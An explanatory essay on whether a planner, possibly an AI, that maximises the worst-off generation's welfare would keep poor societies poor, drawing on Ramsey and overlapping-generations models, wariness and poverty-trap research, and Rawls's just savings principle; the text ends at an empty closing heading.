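# Would an AI planner that maximises the minimum welfare across generations be caught in low-welfare traps?

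## Maximin over time, wariness and poverty traps

Maximin over time ranks possible futures only by the welfare of the worst-off generation in each. The rule has an awkward implication for a planner, meaning a single decision-maker who sets consumption and investment for a whole society at every date, when the society is poor but could grow rich. Growth requires investment, which means someone must consume less. If the people alive today do so, they become the worst-off generation, so a planner who follows the rule will not cut their consumption. An AI system that ran an economy on this objective would face the same choice, though nearly everything known about the problem comes from economic theory about human societies.

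Separate theoretical work studies poverty traps, in which a poor economy stays poor because it started poor. In some of these models, people worry especially about the worst period of their own lives, which changes how easily the economy gets stuck. This worry is much like maximin, which suggests that a maximin planner might get stuck too.

### The planner's problem

The standard setting goes back to Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much of its output a nation should save. As Partha Dasgupta explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), Ramsey treated people as identical, so the model needs only one person at each date, and a period of time and a generation become the same thing. Ha-Huy and Nguyen (2019), in *Saving and dissaving under Ramsey-Rawls criterion*, use a version with separate periods. Society enters period t with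 a stock of capital k_t, which yields output f(k_t). The planner splits that output between consumption now, c_t, and capital for the next period:

c_t + k_{t+1} ≤ f(k_t)

Output rises with capital, but each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before. To keep the capital stock k constant, the planner must use k of the output f(k) to replace it, which leaves net output, f(k) − k, to consume. Net output peaks at the golden rule stock, where one more unit of capital adds exactly one unit of output, f′(k) = 1. Below that stock, a society with more capital can consume more for ever. Above it, an extra unit of capital adds less output than is needed to replace it.

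Take the production function f(k) = 4√k. A society with one unit of capital produces 4, puts 1 back and can consume 3 in every period. The golden rule is a stock of 4, which would support consumption of 4 for ever. If the planner puts back 1.5 units instead of 1, the first generation consumes 2.5, which is 0.5 less than before, and every later generation can consume about 3.4, which is 0.4 more.

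### Three ways to rank futures

Write u(c_t) for the welfare that generation t gets from its consumption. Discounted utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare and gives later generations smaller weights, through a factor β between 0 and 1:

β⁰u(c_0) + β¹u(c_1) + β²u(c_2) + … = Σ βᵗu(c_t)

It cares about the total, and a large enough gain to some generations can make up for any loss to another. Maximin over time looks only at

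inf u(c_t)

where "inf" stands for the lowest welfare in the stream, or the level that welfare sinks towards if it keeps falling without ever reaching a floor. The mixed objective adds the two together,

Σ βᵗu(c_t) + a · inf u(c_t)

with a positive number a that sets how much the lowest generation counts on top of its place in the sum.

Three short streams, each giving the welfare of three successive generations, show how far the objectives disagree.

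| Stream | Discounted sum (β = 0.9) | Minimum | Mixed (a = 1) | Mixed (a = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5) | 13.55 | 5 | 18.55 | 63.55 |
| (4, 9, 9) | 19.39 | 4 | 23.39 | 59.39 |
| (6, 6, 3) | 13.83 | 3 | 16.83 | 43.83 |

In the stream (4, 9, 9), the first generation gives up some welfare so that later generations can have more. The discounted sum ranks this stream highest. Maximin ranks (5, 5, 5) above it, because the first generation would lose one unit under (4, 9, 9), even though later generations would gain a total of eight. The mixed objective favours (4, 9, 9) when a is small and (5, 5, 5) once a exceeds 5.84.

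Discounting does not always favour growth, however. With β = 0.2 the discounted sum ranks (6, 6, 3) first, which benefits the first two generations by making the last worse off. Ha-Huy and Nguyen observe that maximising this sum always sacrifices some generations, early ones when capital is productive enough to reward waiting and distant ones when it is not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry Dasgupta works through a simple economy in which capital returns 5% a year and welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption. A planner who discounts future welfare at 3% a year saves 40% of output. One who discounts at 0.1%, the rate in Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change, saves 98%, however poor the society is at the start. Dasgupta calls that figure outlandish. It is relevant to the objection that maximin protects the first generation too much, because it shows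 how much a discounted sum can demand of that generation.

### People who live for two periods

In the overlapping-generations model, unlike in Ramsey's setting, each person has both a youth and an old age. People work when young, consume part of their wage and save the rest, then live off the savings and their return when old. At any date, the young of one generation live alongside the old of the previous one. The savings of the young become the capital that the next generation of workers uses. Firms pay capital its marginal product, f′(k), and workers receive the rest, f(k) − k f′(k). An equilibrium is a path of prices and quantities on which every household maximises its utility, every firm maximises its profit and all markets clear. The path of capital results from many people's private decisions about saving for their own old age, and nobody in the model chooses it directly.

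Pham and Pham (2025), in *Wariness and Poverty Traps*, add to this model what they call wariness, a person's concern for the lowest utility in any period of their own life. A person who consumes c when young and d when old has lifetime utility

U = (1 − λ)(u(c) + βu(d)) + λ min{u(c), u(d)}

Here β is the person's own discount factor for old age, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of wariness. A person with λ = 0 is the ordinary textbook consumer, while one with λ = 1 cares only about the worse of the two periods. For example, if β = 1, a life with utilities 6 and 3 has a larger sum than a life with utilities 4 and 4. People prefer the uneven life if their λ is below one half and the even life if it is above.

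Both c and d belong to the same person, and forgetting this causes much of the confusion about traps and maximin. A wary person compares their own youth with their own old age and has no view about their grandchildren. Imagine a society in which one generation lives at (5, 5), the next at (4, 4), the next at (3, 3), and so on down. Each life is level. Each person would like more, but even at λ = 1 their preferences don't take into account the decline from one life to the next. A maximin planner would judge the whole sequence by the welfare of its worst-off generation.

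The formulas are still closely related. Pham and Pham describe theirs as a finite-horizon version of Σ βᵗu(c_t) + a · inf u(c_t), which Aloisio Araujo and co-authors had used for consumers who live for ever. Ha-Huy and Nguyen use the same expression as a planner's objective, with each date representing a generation. So the mathematics carries over to the planner, but a result about what wary savers do in a market does not.

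### Traps, collapse and stagnation

Pham and Pham define a poverty trap as a capital level k̄ such that any economy starting below k̄ stays below it from some date onwards. They say an economy collapses if its capital falls towards zero in the long run.

Collapse can happen in the model because saving comes out of wages. An economy with little capital pays low wages, so its young people save little, and the next generation may inherit even less capital per worker. With logarithmic utility, and machines that substitute poorly for labour, a sufficiently productive economy has a threshold below which capital shrinks to nothing and above which it settles at a positive level. The threshold exists even without wariness, which raises it under some conditions and lowers it under others.

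Stagnation is a different problem, in which capital and welfare stay at their starting level although the society could reach a higher one. Ha-Huy and Nguyen prove that a maximin planner who starts below the golden rule stagnates in this way. In the example above, the planner keeps one unit of capital and everybody consumes 3 forever, although the society could have reached 4.

Taken literally, Pham and Pham's definition of a trap also covers the stagnating society. If every poor society stays where it starts, then one that starts below k̄ remains below it, for any k̄ up to the golden rule level. But no generation in the stagnating society is poorer than the first. If that society is given a second unit of capital, the maximin planner will keep it, and consumption will rise to about 3.66 and stay there. In a collapsing economy, by contrast, capital still dwindles away after a gift too small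 to lift it over its threshold.

### How firm the evidence for traps is

Economists who look for traps in data mostly study households. *Poverty Traps*, a February 2026 survey by Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, reserves the term for situations with at least two possible long-run outcomes, the lowest of them absolute poverty, separated by a threshold. Pham and Pham's definition is looser and also covers an economy whose only long-run outcome is a low one. The distinction matters for policy because a large one-off transfer can free someone from a trap in the strict sense, while a person who would end up poor from any starting point needs regular support.

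The most direct test for a poverty trap is to plot households' assets in one survey against their assets some years later. If identical households face a trap, the curve is S-shaped and crosses the line of no change three times, with the threshold at the middle crossing. Researchers also track consumption, since a family near the threshold has good reason to eat less and keep its cattle. They also study individual mechanisms, such as whether better nutrition raises earnings, though such a feedback can be too weak to create a trap.

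Some of the clearest findings on poverty traps come from herders. A 17-year record of 55 households in rural Ethiopia points to a threshold of 15 to 20 cattle, the smallest herd that lets a family move to better pasture with the seasons. The most disputed findings come from Bangladesh, where the development organisation BRAC gave livestock and other assets to 6,732 very poor women. Clare Balboni, Oriana Bandiera and co-authors estimated in 2022 that households above a threshold of about $500 in assets kept accumulating, while those below it slid back into poverty.

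Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, ran the same analysis on seven similar programmes and found no threshold in any of them. They also argue that the Bangladesh data do not support one. David McKenzie sets out their two objections in the World Bank's *The dangers of taking theory too literally*. The first is that the S-shape depends on how the analyst handles the 8.4% of households that reported no assets. The second is that cows cost more in some villages than in others, so households that looked richer after the transfer tended to live in places where assets were growing faster anyway. Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026), in *Why do people stay poor?*, reply that when households differ from one another, an S-shaped curve neither proves nor rules out a trap. They point instead to the gap between households' growth paths, which was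 wider after eleven years than after four, and conclude that at least some of the women were trapped. This defence is reasonable, but it makes a much smaller claim than the S-shaped curve suggested.

An experiment in southern Egypt avoids part of the difficulty because it randomised the size of the transfer. Assaad, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *How Big Does a “Big Push” Need to Be?*, assigned 3,469 poor households to a package with assets worth about $700, a package of roughly half the size, or nothing. If a threshold lay between the two transfers, the assets of households with the larger one should have grown faster. Over the next 40 months, the assets of the half-transfer group grew slightly more, if anything. But a cow there costs about five times the smaller transfer, so the test could miss a threshold at that price for the poorest families.

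Bandiera and colleagues conclude that traps exist in some simple rural economies, typically where one asset such as livestock separates rich from poor, and that the evidence from more advanced settings is inconclusive. Three of the four also worked on the disputed Bangladesh study, but their conclusions are cautious. They cite Edward Jee's pooled analysis of 27 transfer experiments, in which he finds traps in many places but only about a quarter of households caught in them. They find little direct evidence of traps for whole societies, and they leave aside models that treat a country as one agent. None of these household studies tests the mechanism in Pham and Pham's model, where low wages lead to low saving, and that kind of trap is still mainly a theoretical possibility for an entire economy.

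### Where the disagreement lies

People who accept all of this can still disagree about maximin. The harshest view is that poverty traps are a reason to reject it, because maximising the minimum leaves poor societies poor, whether they decline or stay at the same level. A rival view blames markets, because nobody in the overlapping-generations model chooses the path of capital, and a planner who does choose it may avoid collapse even while considering only the minimum. Defenders of maximin can grant that the poor society stays poor but deny that this is a fault, since no generation then has to make sacrifices for richer ones. Others would keep the minimum as one term among several, as in the mixed objective, but they need to explain how much early hardship a richer future can justify.

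## The case from overlapping-generations models

Capital is scarce in a poor economy, so it earns a high return. Someone who saves at a high return can expect to be richer in old age than in youth, which makes youth the worst period of their life. If they care especially about their worst period, they will consume more while young and save less. When a whole generation does this, an economy that already had little capital passes little on to the next generation. This is the best reason to suspect that concern for the minimum produces traps. Pham and Pham formalise the argument in a model, though some of their results count against it.

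### Where the idea of wariness comes from

Araujo, Novinski and Páscoa wrote *General Equilibrium, Wariness and Bubbles* to explain bubbles in asset prices, and they do not discuss poverty. They call consumers wary if they overlook gains in the remote future but not losses. Their main example is a consumer who lives for ever, whose utility Pham and Pham reduce to two periods. Araujo and colleagues prove that the infinitely lived consumer behaves like someone who is unsure how to discount the future and always uses the most pessimistic weights. These give every date its ordinary weight and add a fixed extra weight to whichever date turns out worst.

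In *Effects of Wariness on Economic Growth in Overlapping Generations Models*, Pham and Pham (2024) use production functions that exclude low-welfare traps. Their 2025 paper allows for such traps.

Pham and Pham cite psychological studies by Daniel Kahneman and others as evidence that people think this way. The studies found that patients judge a painful medical procedure largely by its worst moment and its end. Because findings about how people remember pain provide little evidence about how a young worker decides how much to save for old age, wariness is best treated as an assumption with interesting consequences.

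### How a wary person saves

Dividing the lifetime utility function by 1 − λ changes nobody's choices and makes the problem easier to read. The person now maximises

u(c) + βu(d) + γ min{u(c), u(d)}, where γ = λ/(1 − λ)

An unwary person has γ = 0, and γ grows without limit as λ approaches 1. The young person earns a wage w, saves s and consumes c = w − s. In old age they consume d = Rs, where R is the return on a unit of savings, including the unit itself. A return of R = 4 over thirty years equals growth of a little under 5% a year.

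The weight γ always falls on the worse of the two periods. Suppose that is old age. The person then maximises u(c) + (β + γ)u(d), just like an unwary person with the higher discount factor β + γ, and the best choice satisfies

u′(w − s) = (β + γ)R u′(Rs)

An extra unit of consumption adds less utility the more a person already consumes. Someone who consumes more when young than when old therefore has u′(c) below u′(d), so the equation can hold only if R < 1/(β + γ).

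If youth is the worse period, the person maximises (1 + γ)u(c) + βu(d), like an unwary person with the lower discount factor β/(1 + γ). The same reasoning shows that this requires R > (1 + γ)/β. At any return between those two values, the person makes the periods equal, so that w − s = Rs, and saves

s = w/(1 + R)

Whether wariness raises or lowers saving depends on βR. If βR is below 1, an unwary person plans to consume less in old age than in youth, so wariness raises saving by moving consumption towards old age. If βR is above 1, an unwary person plans to consume less in youth than in old age, so wariness lowers saving. The table shows how much a person with a wage of 12, logarithmic utility and β = 1 would save.

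| Degree of wariness | R = 0.25 | R = 1 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| λ = 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| λ = 0.75 or more | 9.6 | 6 | 2.4 |

At R = 4, the unwary person consumes 6 when young and 24 when old. With λ = 0.5, the person consumes 8 and 16. From λ = 0.75 upwards, consumption is 9.6 in both periods, because more wariness has no effect once the two are equal.

The same rule explains the growth results in the 2024 paper. Pham and Pham prove that, in models where an economy can grow forever, wariness slows growth if and only if the return on capital is high, and speeds it up if and only if the return is low.

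### From wages to the next generation's capital

If there are n workers in each generation for every worker in the one before, the savings of the young determine the next generation's capital per worker:

n k_{t+1} = s(w_t, R_{t+1})

The wage depends on the capital in place when the young start work, w_t = f(k_t) − k_t f′(k_t), and the return on their savings depends on the capital those savings provide for the next period, R_{t+1} = f′(k_{t+1}). Each saver takes this return as given, although their combined saving determines it.

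Whether this process can trap an economy depends on how well capital and labour substitute for each other. Pham and Pham use a standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

f(k) = A(ak^ρ + 1 − a)^{1/ρ}

Here A is productivity, a is the weight on capital, and ρ, which is always below 1, determines how easily machines and workers can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is close to 1, machines can do almost anything workers can. When ρ is very negative, machines and workers are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. The dividing line is ρ = 0, where the elasticity is one. Pham and Pham cite an estimate by Rainer Klump and co-authors, from American data for 1953 to 1998, that puts the elasticity significantly below one, so negative values of ρ are realistic.

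When ρ is negative, wages fall faster than capital as an economy gets poorer. With A = 3.6, a = 0.3 and ρ = −0.6, workers receive 70% of output at one unit of capital per worker, 37% at a tenth of a unit, and under 4% at a thousandth. At that point the shortage of capital limits production, and nearly all output goes to the owners of capital. These are the old, who consume what they receive, so the young have almost nothing to save from.

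A trap follows even if nobody is wary. With logarithmic utility, an unwary person saves the fraction β/(1 + β) of their wage whatever the return, so

k_{t+1} = β/(1 + β) · w(k_t)/n

With β = 1 and n = 1.1, people save half their wages and the workforce grows by a tenth each generation. Starting from 0.1 units of capital per worker, the economy doubles its capital in one generation. Starting from 0.001, it loses more than half. The threshold is about 0.006. Below it capital shrinks to nothing, and above it capital settles at about 1.28. If productivity were below about 1.73, wages could never support enough saving, and the economy would collapse from any starting point.

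In the unwary economy, Pham and Pham prove that the capital threshold for escaping the trap falls when people are more patient or production is more efficient. The threshold rises with the parameter *a*, which some economists interpret as the share of goods whose production machines have automated. On that reading, a more automated economy needs more capital to escape. Making capital and labour easier to substitute can raise or lower the threshold.

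### Which way wariness moves the threshold

Pham and Pham prove two theorems, both for low wariness, showing that more wariness can shrink or enlarge the trap. The first applies when productivity is low. If the return on capital stays below 1/(β + γ) however scarce capital becomes, everyone expects to be poorer in old age, and wary people save more than unwary ones. More wariness then lowers the threshold and shrinks the trap. The second applies when productivity is high. If the return stays above (1 + γ)/β however abundant capital becomes, everyone is poorer in youth, wary people save less, and more wariness enlarges the trap.

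Pham and Pham conclude from the favourable result that moderate wariness would be good for a developing country, but the theorem's conditions give this little support. With their CES production function, returns that low can sustain an economy only if n is below 1/(1 + β + γ). For β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, each generation of workers would have to be at least 41% smaller than the last. If the population is steady or growing, the economy collapses from every starting point, and a little wariness cannot prevent this. The version of the unfavourable theorem with explicit formulas also has an awkward condition, that β is above 1, which means people care more about their old age than about their youth.

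The saving rule applies to more cases than either theorem. With logarithmic utility and a single equilibrium path, a small amount of wariness lowers the threshold if βR is below 1 there and raises it if βR is above 1. When ρ is negative, βR can be below 1 at the threshold only if −ρ exceeds n(1 + β). For β = 1 and n = 1.1, this requires an elasticity of substitution below about 0.31. Otherwise, the threshold lies where capital is scarce and returns are high, so wariness raises it and makes the trap worse.

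In one numerical example, they keep a = 0.3, ρ = −0.6 and n = 1.1, and set λ = 1, which is full wariness. With A = 3.6, the threshold is 0.564, and economies that start above it settle at 2.268. The threshold for unwary people with β = 1 was 0.006, so full wariness raises it more than ninetyfold. Impatience does not explain the gap, because the unwary threshold is still only about 0.017 with β = 0.5.

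Suppose this society starts with half a unit of capital per worker, which gives a wage of 1.72. Unwary young people with β = 1 save half of their wage, which leaves their successors 0.78 units each. Wary young people expect a return of about 2.5, so they can consume equally in both periods of life by saving only 29% of their wage, which leaves their successors 0.45 units each. Those successors earn less and, because the return has risen, save a smaller share of their wage, so the next generation has 0.37. Each wary generation consumes the same amount in youth and old age, but that amount falls over five generations, from 1.22 to 1.20, 1.13, 0.90 and 0.48. Although every generation protects its own worst period, the fifth consumes less than half as much in that period as the first did.

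Low productivity makes full wariness even more dangerous. When λ = 1, every path collapses if A = 2, and no path survives unless A is at least about 2.97. Unwary people can sustain the A = 2 economy from a threshold of about 0.03 if β = 1, but they need to be fairly patient. If β is below about 0.76, the economy collapses even without wariness.

Wariness also does harm above the threshold. When A = 3.6, the wary economy ends up with 2.27 units of capital, compared with 1.28 in the unwary one. Yet the wary consume only 1.01 in each period of life, while the unwary consume 1.41 when young and 1.15 when old. Because the workforce grows by a tenth each generation, the golden rule capital stock is the one at which the return equals 1.1. Both economies have more capital than this, and the wary one exceeds it by much more. Each wary person saves more to make up for the low return, but their combined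 saving lowers the return further, so they consume less in their worst period than the unwary do in theirs.

*Endogenous discounting, wariness, and efficient capital taxation* (Araujo, Gama and colleagues, 2019) also addresses excessive saving. In its model, wary consumers who live for ever hold money against losses in the distant future, and the paper proposes a tax on money balances to stop them from saving too much. Such oversaving fits poorly with the simple story that concern for the minimum keeps societies poor by discouraging saving.

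### One starting point, several futures

A threshold separates economies by how much capital they start with. Wariness can also make more than one future possible for an economy with a given starting stock.

In the standard model without wariness, economists rule this out by assuming that the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures people's willingness to move consumption between youth and old age when the return changes, is at least one. A higher return then never reduces saving, and each starting stock leads to exactly one equilibrium path. Pham and Pham prove that an elasticity of at least one no longer guarantees this when wariness is high enough for everyone to equalise consumption in youth and old age at every possible return. People then save w/(1 + R), which falls as the return rises, whatever their utility function. With the CES production function and a negative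 ρ, wariness that high means λ = 1.

Expectations can then be self-fulfilling. If the young expect a high return, they save little because a small amount will provide for old age. Capital is then scarce when they retire, so the return is high. If they expect a low return, they save a lot, capital is abundant, and the return is low. Both outcomes are possible only if the return falls steeply as capital accumulates, which happens when capital and labour are very poor substitutes.

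In Pham and Pham's example, A = 3, a = 0.3, ρ = −3, n = 1.1 and λ = 1, and society starts with one unit of capital per worker. The wage is 2.1. The capital that the young leave to the next generation must satisfy

1.1 k_1 (1 + f′(k_1)) = 2.1

This equation has three solutions. Pham and Pham give them as about 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6, although the middle one is closer to 0.99.

| Next period's capital | Savings out of the wage of 2.1 | Return R | Consumption in each period of life | What follows |
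|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.45 | 3.69 | 1.65 | Collapse |
| 0.99 | 1.08 | 0.94 | 1.02 | Three continuations are again possible |
| 1.60 | 1.76 | 0.19 | 0.34 | Capital rises to about 2.95 |

On the path that begins with 0.41, the next value is about 0.04, and by then the economy cannot recover, whatever people expect. The young people who set off the collapse benefit from it, consuming 1.65 in each period. Their children consume 0.19, and their grandchildren almost nothing.

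Pham and Pham contrast this collapse with the path on which capital settles at a stable level, but consumption is also very low there. The return on capital is about 0.02, so people who want equal consumption in both periods of life have to save 98% of their wages, and they consume only about 0.06 in each. Almost all of the economy's output goes into replacing capital that adds very little to output. A society that kept one unit of capital per worker could divide 1.9 units of consumption per worker between young and old in every period. At the stable level of 2.95 units, it can divide only about 0.12. The example shows that wariness can produce several equilibria, but a society should want neither of the two extreme paths.

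This differs from the usual account of how a whole society gets stuck. Bandiera and colleagues trace that account to Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, who argued in 1943 that a factory may fail in a poor country for lack of customers, while many factories built together would create customers for one another. In his account, one firm's investment makes investment more profitable for others, whereas in the wary economy one person's saving makes saving less profitable for others, who respond by saving more. A coordinated push would move Rosenstein-Rodan's economy to a better equilibrium, but in Pham and Pham's example a push towards more saving could avert the collapse and still leave everyone with almost nothing to consume.

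Several equilibria can also occur at modest levels of wariness. In another of Pham and Pham's examples, with λ of about 0.2, an economy that starts with 1.5 units of capital can have 0.86, 0.955 or 1.17 in the next period. People are poorer in youth in the first case, equally well off in youth and old age in the second, and poorer in old age in the third. But every path leads to collapse, because productivity is too low to sustain any positive level of capital.

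### Traps without wariness, and wariness without traps

An economy can have a trap without any wariness, as the threshold of 0.006 showed, and full wariness does not always produce one. Pham and Pham prove that when ρ is between 0 and 1, an economy with full wariness (λ = 1) converges to the same positive level of capital from any starting point. Workers in such an economy can produce something without machines, so wages never fall to zero, and even people who care only about their worst period save enough for capital to recover.

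When λ is 0 in the three-solution example, the economy collapses from every starting point for any β up to 1. Wariness makes survival possible in that economy, though with very low welfare.

So concern for the minimum causes these traps only in an economy where wages shrink faster than capital and the next generation's capital comes out of those wages. The general idea of such traps is much older than the concept of wariness. Bandiera and colleagues credit Robert Solow with showing in 1956 that an economy can have several possible long-run outcomes, including a poor one, if saving depends on income. One reason he considered for this dependence was that people close to subsistence can save almost nothing.

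The added effect of wariness can still be large. It raised one threshold from 0.006 to 0.564, and it can make an economy's future depend on what its young people expect. Both effects come from how savers respond to a market return that none of them controls, whereas a planner would choose the next generation's capital directly.

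## The objection that a maximin planner keeps a poor society poor

Low wages and self-fulfilling expectations can't trap a planner who sets the next generation's capital directly. But economists raised a simpler objection to maximin long before anyone wrote about wariness, and it applies even without a market. The first generation to save in a poor society would become its worst-off, so the planner only replaces worn-out capital, and the society stays as poor as it began.

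### Why the planner never adds to capital

Ha-Huy and Nguyen consider any increasing production function that is concave, meaning that each extra unit of capital adds no more output than the one before. They prove that, from a starting stock k_0 below the golden rule, exactly one path maximises the welfare of the worst-off generation. On that path, capital stays at k_0 for ever and every generation consumes f(k_0) − k_0.

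Kenneth Arrow had reached the same conclusion for economies where output is a fixed multiple of capital. The newer theorem covers those economies and ones with diminishing returns. It also holds where no golden rule exists because extra capital always produces more than is needed to replace it. For instance, if output is always double the capital stock, consumption could rise without limit, but the maximin planner would still hold consumption at its starting level.

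A short argument gives most of the theorem without assuming concavity. Suppose only that f is continuous and increasing, and let G be the highest net output at any stock up to the one society starts with:

G = max { f(k) − k : 0 ≤ k ≤ k_0 }

No plan can guarantee every generation more than G. Suppose the planner promises everyone at least G + δ, where δ is some positive amount, however small. Since f(k_0) − k_0 is at most G, the first generation can leave no more than

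k_1 ≤ f(k_0) − G − δ ≤ k_0 − δ

Capital has fallen by at least δ. The new stock also lies between 0 and k_0, so by the same reasoning capital falls by at least δ again in the next generation. After more than k_0/δ periods, capital would have to be negative, so the planner must break the promise at some point.

The planner can always achieve G itself. If net output is highest at some stock k* below k_0, the first generation consumes the difference between k_0 and k*, and later generations keep capital at k*. If net output is highest at k_0, every generation keeps capital there.

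Setting δ to zero shows that the best plans, which guarantee exactly G, can never let capital rise from one period to the next. If f is concave and capital starts below the golden rule, k_0 is the only stock in the range that yields G. Capital cannot fall either, because it would settle at a lower level where net output was below G, and consumption could not stay at G forever. So capital stays at k_0. Capital also cannot rise under these plans when the production function has thresholds, where net output can dip before it climbs.

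When a society's capital stock is strictly above the golden rule level, it has more capital than it needs to sustain the highest constant consumption. The planner must guarantee every generation golden rule consumption, but maximin does not determine who should get the surplus, so many paths tie.

### A society that could be five times richer

Let the production function be f(k) = 2√k + 0.9k, where k is capital. Capital produces 2√k of new goods each period, and nine-tenths of the capital survives into the next. Net output is 2√k − 0.1k, which is 1.9 at one unit of capital and peaks at 10 at 100 units. Starting from one unit, the maximin planner holds consumption at 1.9 forever.

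If the first generation consumed 1.8 instead, it would leave 1.1 units of capital, and every later generation could consume about 1.99. The planner rejects all such exchanges, however small the sacrifice, even though close to the starting point each later generation would gain about nine-tenths of what the first gives up.

Several generations could also share the saving. If 22 generations in a row consumed 1.8, capital would pass 100 units, and everyone after them could consume 10. If each gave up only 0.01, about half a percent of its consumption, reaching that level of capital would take 26 generations.

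| Plan | First generation's consumption | Consumption in the long run | Lowest consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one unit of capital | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| First generation gives up 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.99 | 1.80 |
| 22 generations give up 0.1 each | 1.80 | 10 | 1.80 |
| 26 generations give up 0.01 each | 1.89 | 10 | 1.89 |

Maximin ranks the stagnant plan highest. It also treats a plan that ends at 1.99 as equal to one that ends at 10, because both have a minimum of 1.8. As HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* notes, maximin does not count the gains of better-off generations.

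In the same economy, plans can tie when capital starts above the golden-rule level. With 144 units of capital, net output is only 9.6, so the planner will not keep capital at that level. The present generation could consume 53.6 and leave 100 units, or the planner could spread the surplus over centuries. Maximin ranks these plans equally as long as no generation's consumption falls below 10.

Every stock up to 100 units fits Pham and Pham's definition of a poverty trap here, but capital never collapses. Simmons (1975), in *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, points out that the reasoning against building capital up also applies to running it down, which would make a later generation the worst off. The planner keeps any gift of capital but adds nothing to it, so a donor who wanted everyone there to consume 10 would have to supply all 99 missing units.

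The planner accepts improvements that make no generation worse off. Simmons studies an economy with two kinds of capital, which people can convert into each other one for one. Suppose output is √(k_1 k_2) and neither kind wears out. A society with four units of one kind and one of the other produces 2, but it would produce 2.5 if it split the same total evenly. Simmons has the maximin planner leave both stocks unchanged, with consumption at 2. This is a mistake, because the planner can even out the stocks, let the first generation consume some of the gain, and give every generation about 2.33. The society stagnates only after that. So a poor society whose main problem is waste could grow a good deal under a maximin planner before the theorem applied.

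### More people and better technology

The theorem assumes a constant population and fixed technology. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, considers what happens when the population grows or technology improves.

If the population grows and nobody saves, each generation has less capital per person than the one before. A maximin planner therefore saves just enough to keep capital per person constant. Arrow calculates the share of output this requires as the rate of population growth multiplied by the ratio of capital to output. With population growth of 1% a year and capital worth three years of output, the planner saves 3% of output, but individuals get no richer.

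Technical progress has the opposite effect. If better technology will make future people richer anyway, the present generation is the worst off even when it saves nothing. Arrow concludes that maximin then calls for consuming part of the existing capital (negative saving), if that is possible.

Robert Solow's 1974 work on maximin and growth leads to the same conclusion. Simmons reports that Solow looked for the highest consumption all generations could share, in models with population growth, technical progress and exhaustible resources, and found that maximin requires constant consumption except in "trick cases". If consumption stays constant while technology improves, each generation can pass on less capital than it received.

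The effect can be large. In the square-root economy, suppose technology multiplies the new goods from a given stock of capital by 1.5 in every generation. If capital stays at one unit, successive generations consume 1.9, 2.9, 4.4 and 6.65, and consumption keeps rising. The maximin planner instead lets capital fall to 0.52, then 0.25, then 0.12, and gives every generation about 2.38. The first generation gains 0.48, but its descendants lose all the growth that technology would have brought them.

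Capital falls towards zero on this path, which is what Pham and Pham call collapse, yet no generation consumes less than its parents. Their definition suits their own model, where technology is fixed and an economy cannot keep its consumption if it loses its capital. When technology improves, capital falling towards zero does not reliably indicate that welfare is doing the same.

The calculation also assumes that people can turn capital, such as machines, back into food. If they cannot, the first generation can at most stop replacing machines that wear out, which raises its consumption from 1.9 to 2.0. Later generations still grow richer because improvements in technology outweigh the small loss of capital. The planner does not keep this society poor, but only because the first generation has no way to take more from later ones.

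### Why Rawls made an exception for saving

Economists often call maximin over time the Rawlsian criterion, though the philosopher John Rawls declined to apply it across generations. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing who they would turn out to be. One answer was the difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Economists turned this principle into a rule for maximising the position of the worst off, and some then applied the rule to generations.

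Arrow noticed the difficulty when he reviewed Rawls's book. Rawls wanted people behind the veil of ignorance to agree on a fair rate of saving, but under maximin they would most likely agree to save nothing, because any saving makes the first generation worse off. Simmons puts the result more starkly, quoting the phrase "if the economy starts in poverty it is doomed to poverty".

Rawls, the best-known philosopher associated with maximin, agreed that it would keep a poor society poor and treated this as a reason not to apply it across generations. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, cite his statement that unmodified maximin would lead to "either no saving at all or not enough saving to improve social circumstances". They add that Rawls wanted saving to take place even when the first generation is the least fortunate.

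Utilitarianism, the alternative, also has problems. Arrow observes that if all generations count equally, the present one should save virtually everything because it is such a small part of the whole. He thinks this offends common sense. Discounting later generations gives more reasonable saving rates, but the basis for discounting seems arbitrary to him.

Rawls himself proposed a "just savings principle" with two stages, which Picchio (2024) reconstructs in detail in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*. During the accumulation phase, each generation saves a share of its output that rises with its wealth, because saving is harder for poor generations. Once just institutions are firmly established, society enters a steady state. Justice then requires it to preserve the capital that supports those institutions, but not to add more.

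Rawls's savings principle limits what the difference principle can demand. If the difference principle applied only to people alive today, it could justify consuming capital to help the present poor at the expense of their descendants. The savings principle rules this out. With fixed technology, maximin over time would rule it out too, since the descendants would then be the worst off. However, Rawls requires a poor society to build up its capital, which a maximin planner forbids.

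Rawls's society also stops growing, but at a level he considers sufficient. He thought that a just society did not need great wealth and that beyond some point wealth was more likely to be a hindrance. Suppose just institutions in the square-root economy require consumption of 5. Society could then stop at about 8.6 units of capital, though 100 units would allow twice the consumption. If stagnation itself were the fault, Rawls's steady state would have it too. The more serious complaint against maximin is that it keeps a society wherever it started, even in misery.

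Rawls had more trouble explaining why people behind the veil would agree to save, since they look after their own interests and nobody can repay an earlier generation. He first assumed that they represented family lines and cared about their descendants. That assumption can make saving worthwhile, as it can be when savers get some of the benefit back in old age. But Arrow asked why family feeling should count when national feeling or envy did not, and the philosopher Jane English objected that Rawls had assumed his conclusion.

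He later dropped the assumption about families and instead had people behind the veil choose the savings principle they would want all previous generations to have followed. Anyone with predecessors would want them to have saved. But the first generation to save has no predecessors who saved, and people behind the veil do not know whether they belong to it.

### Picchio's case for continual growth

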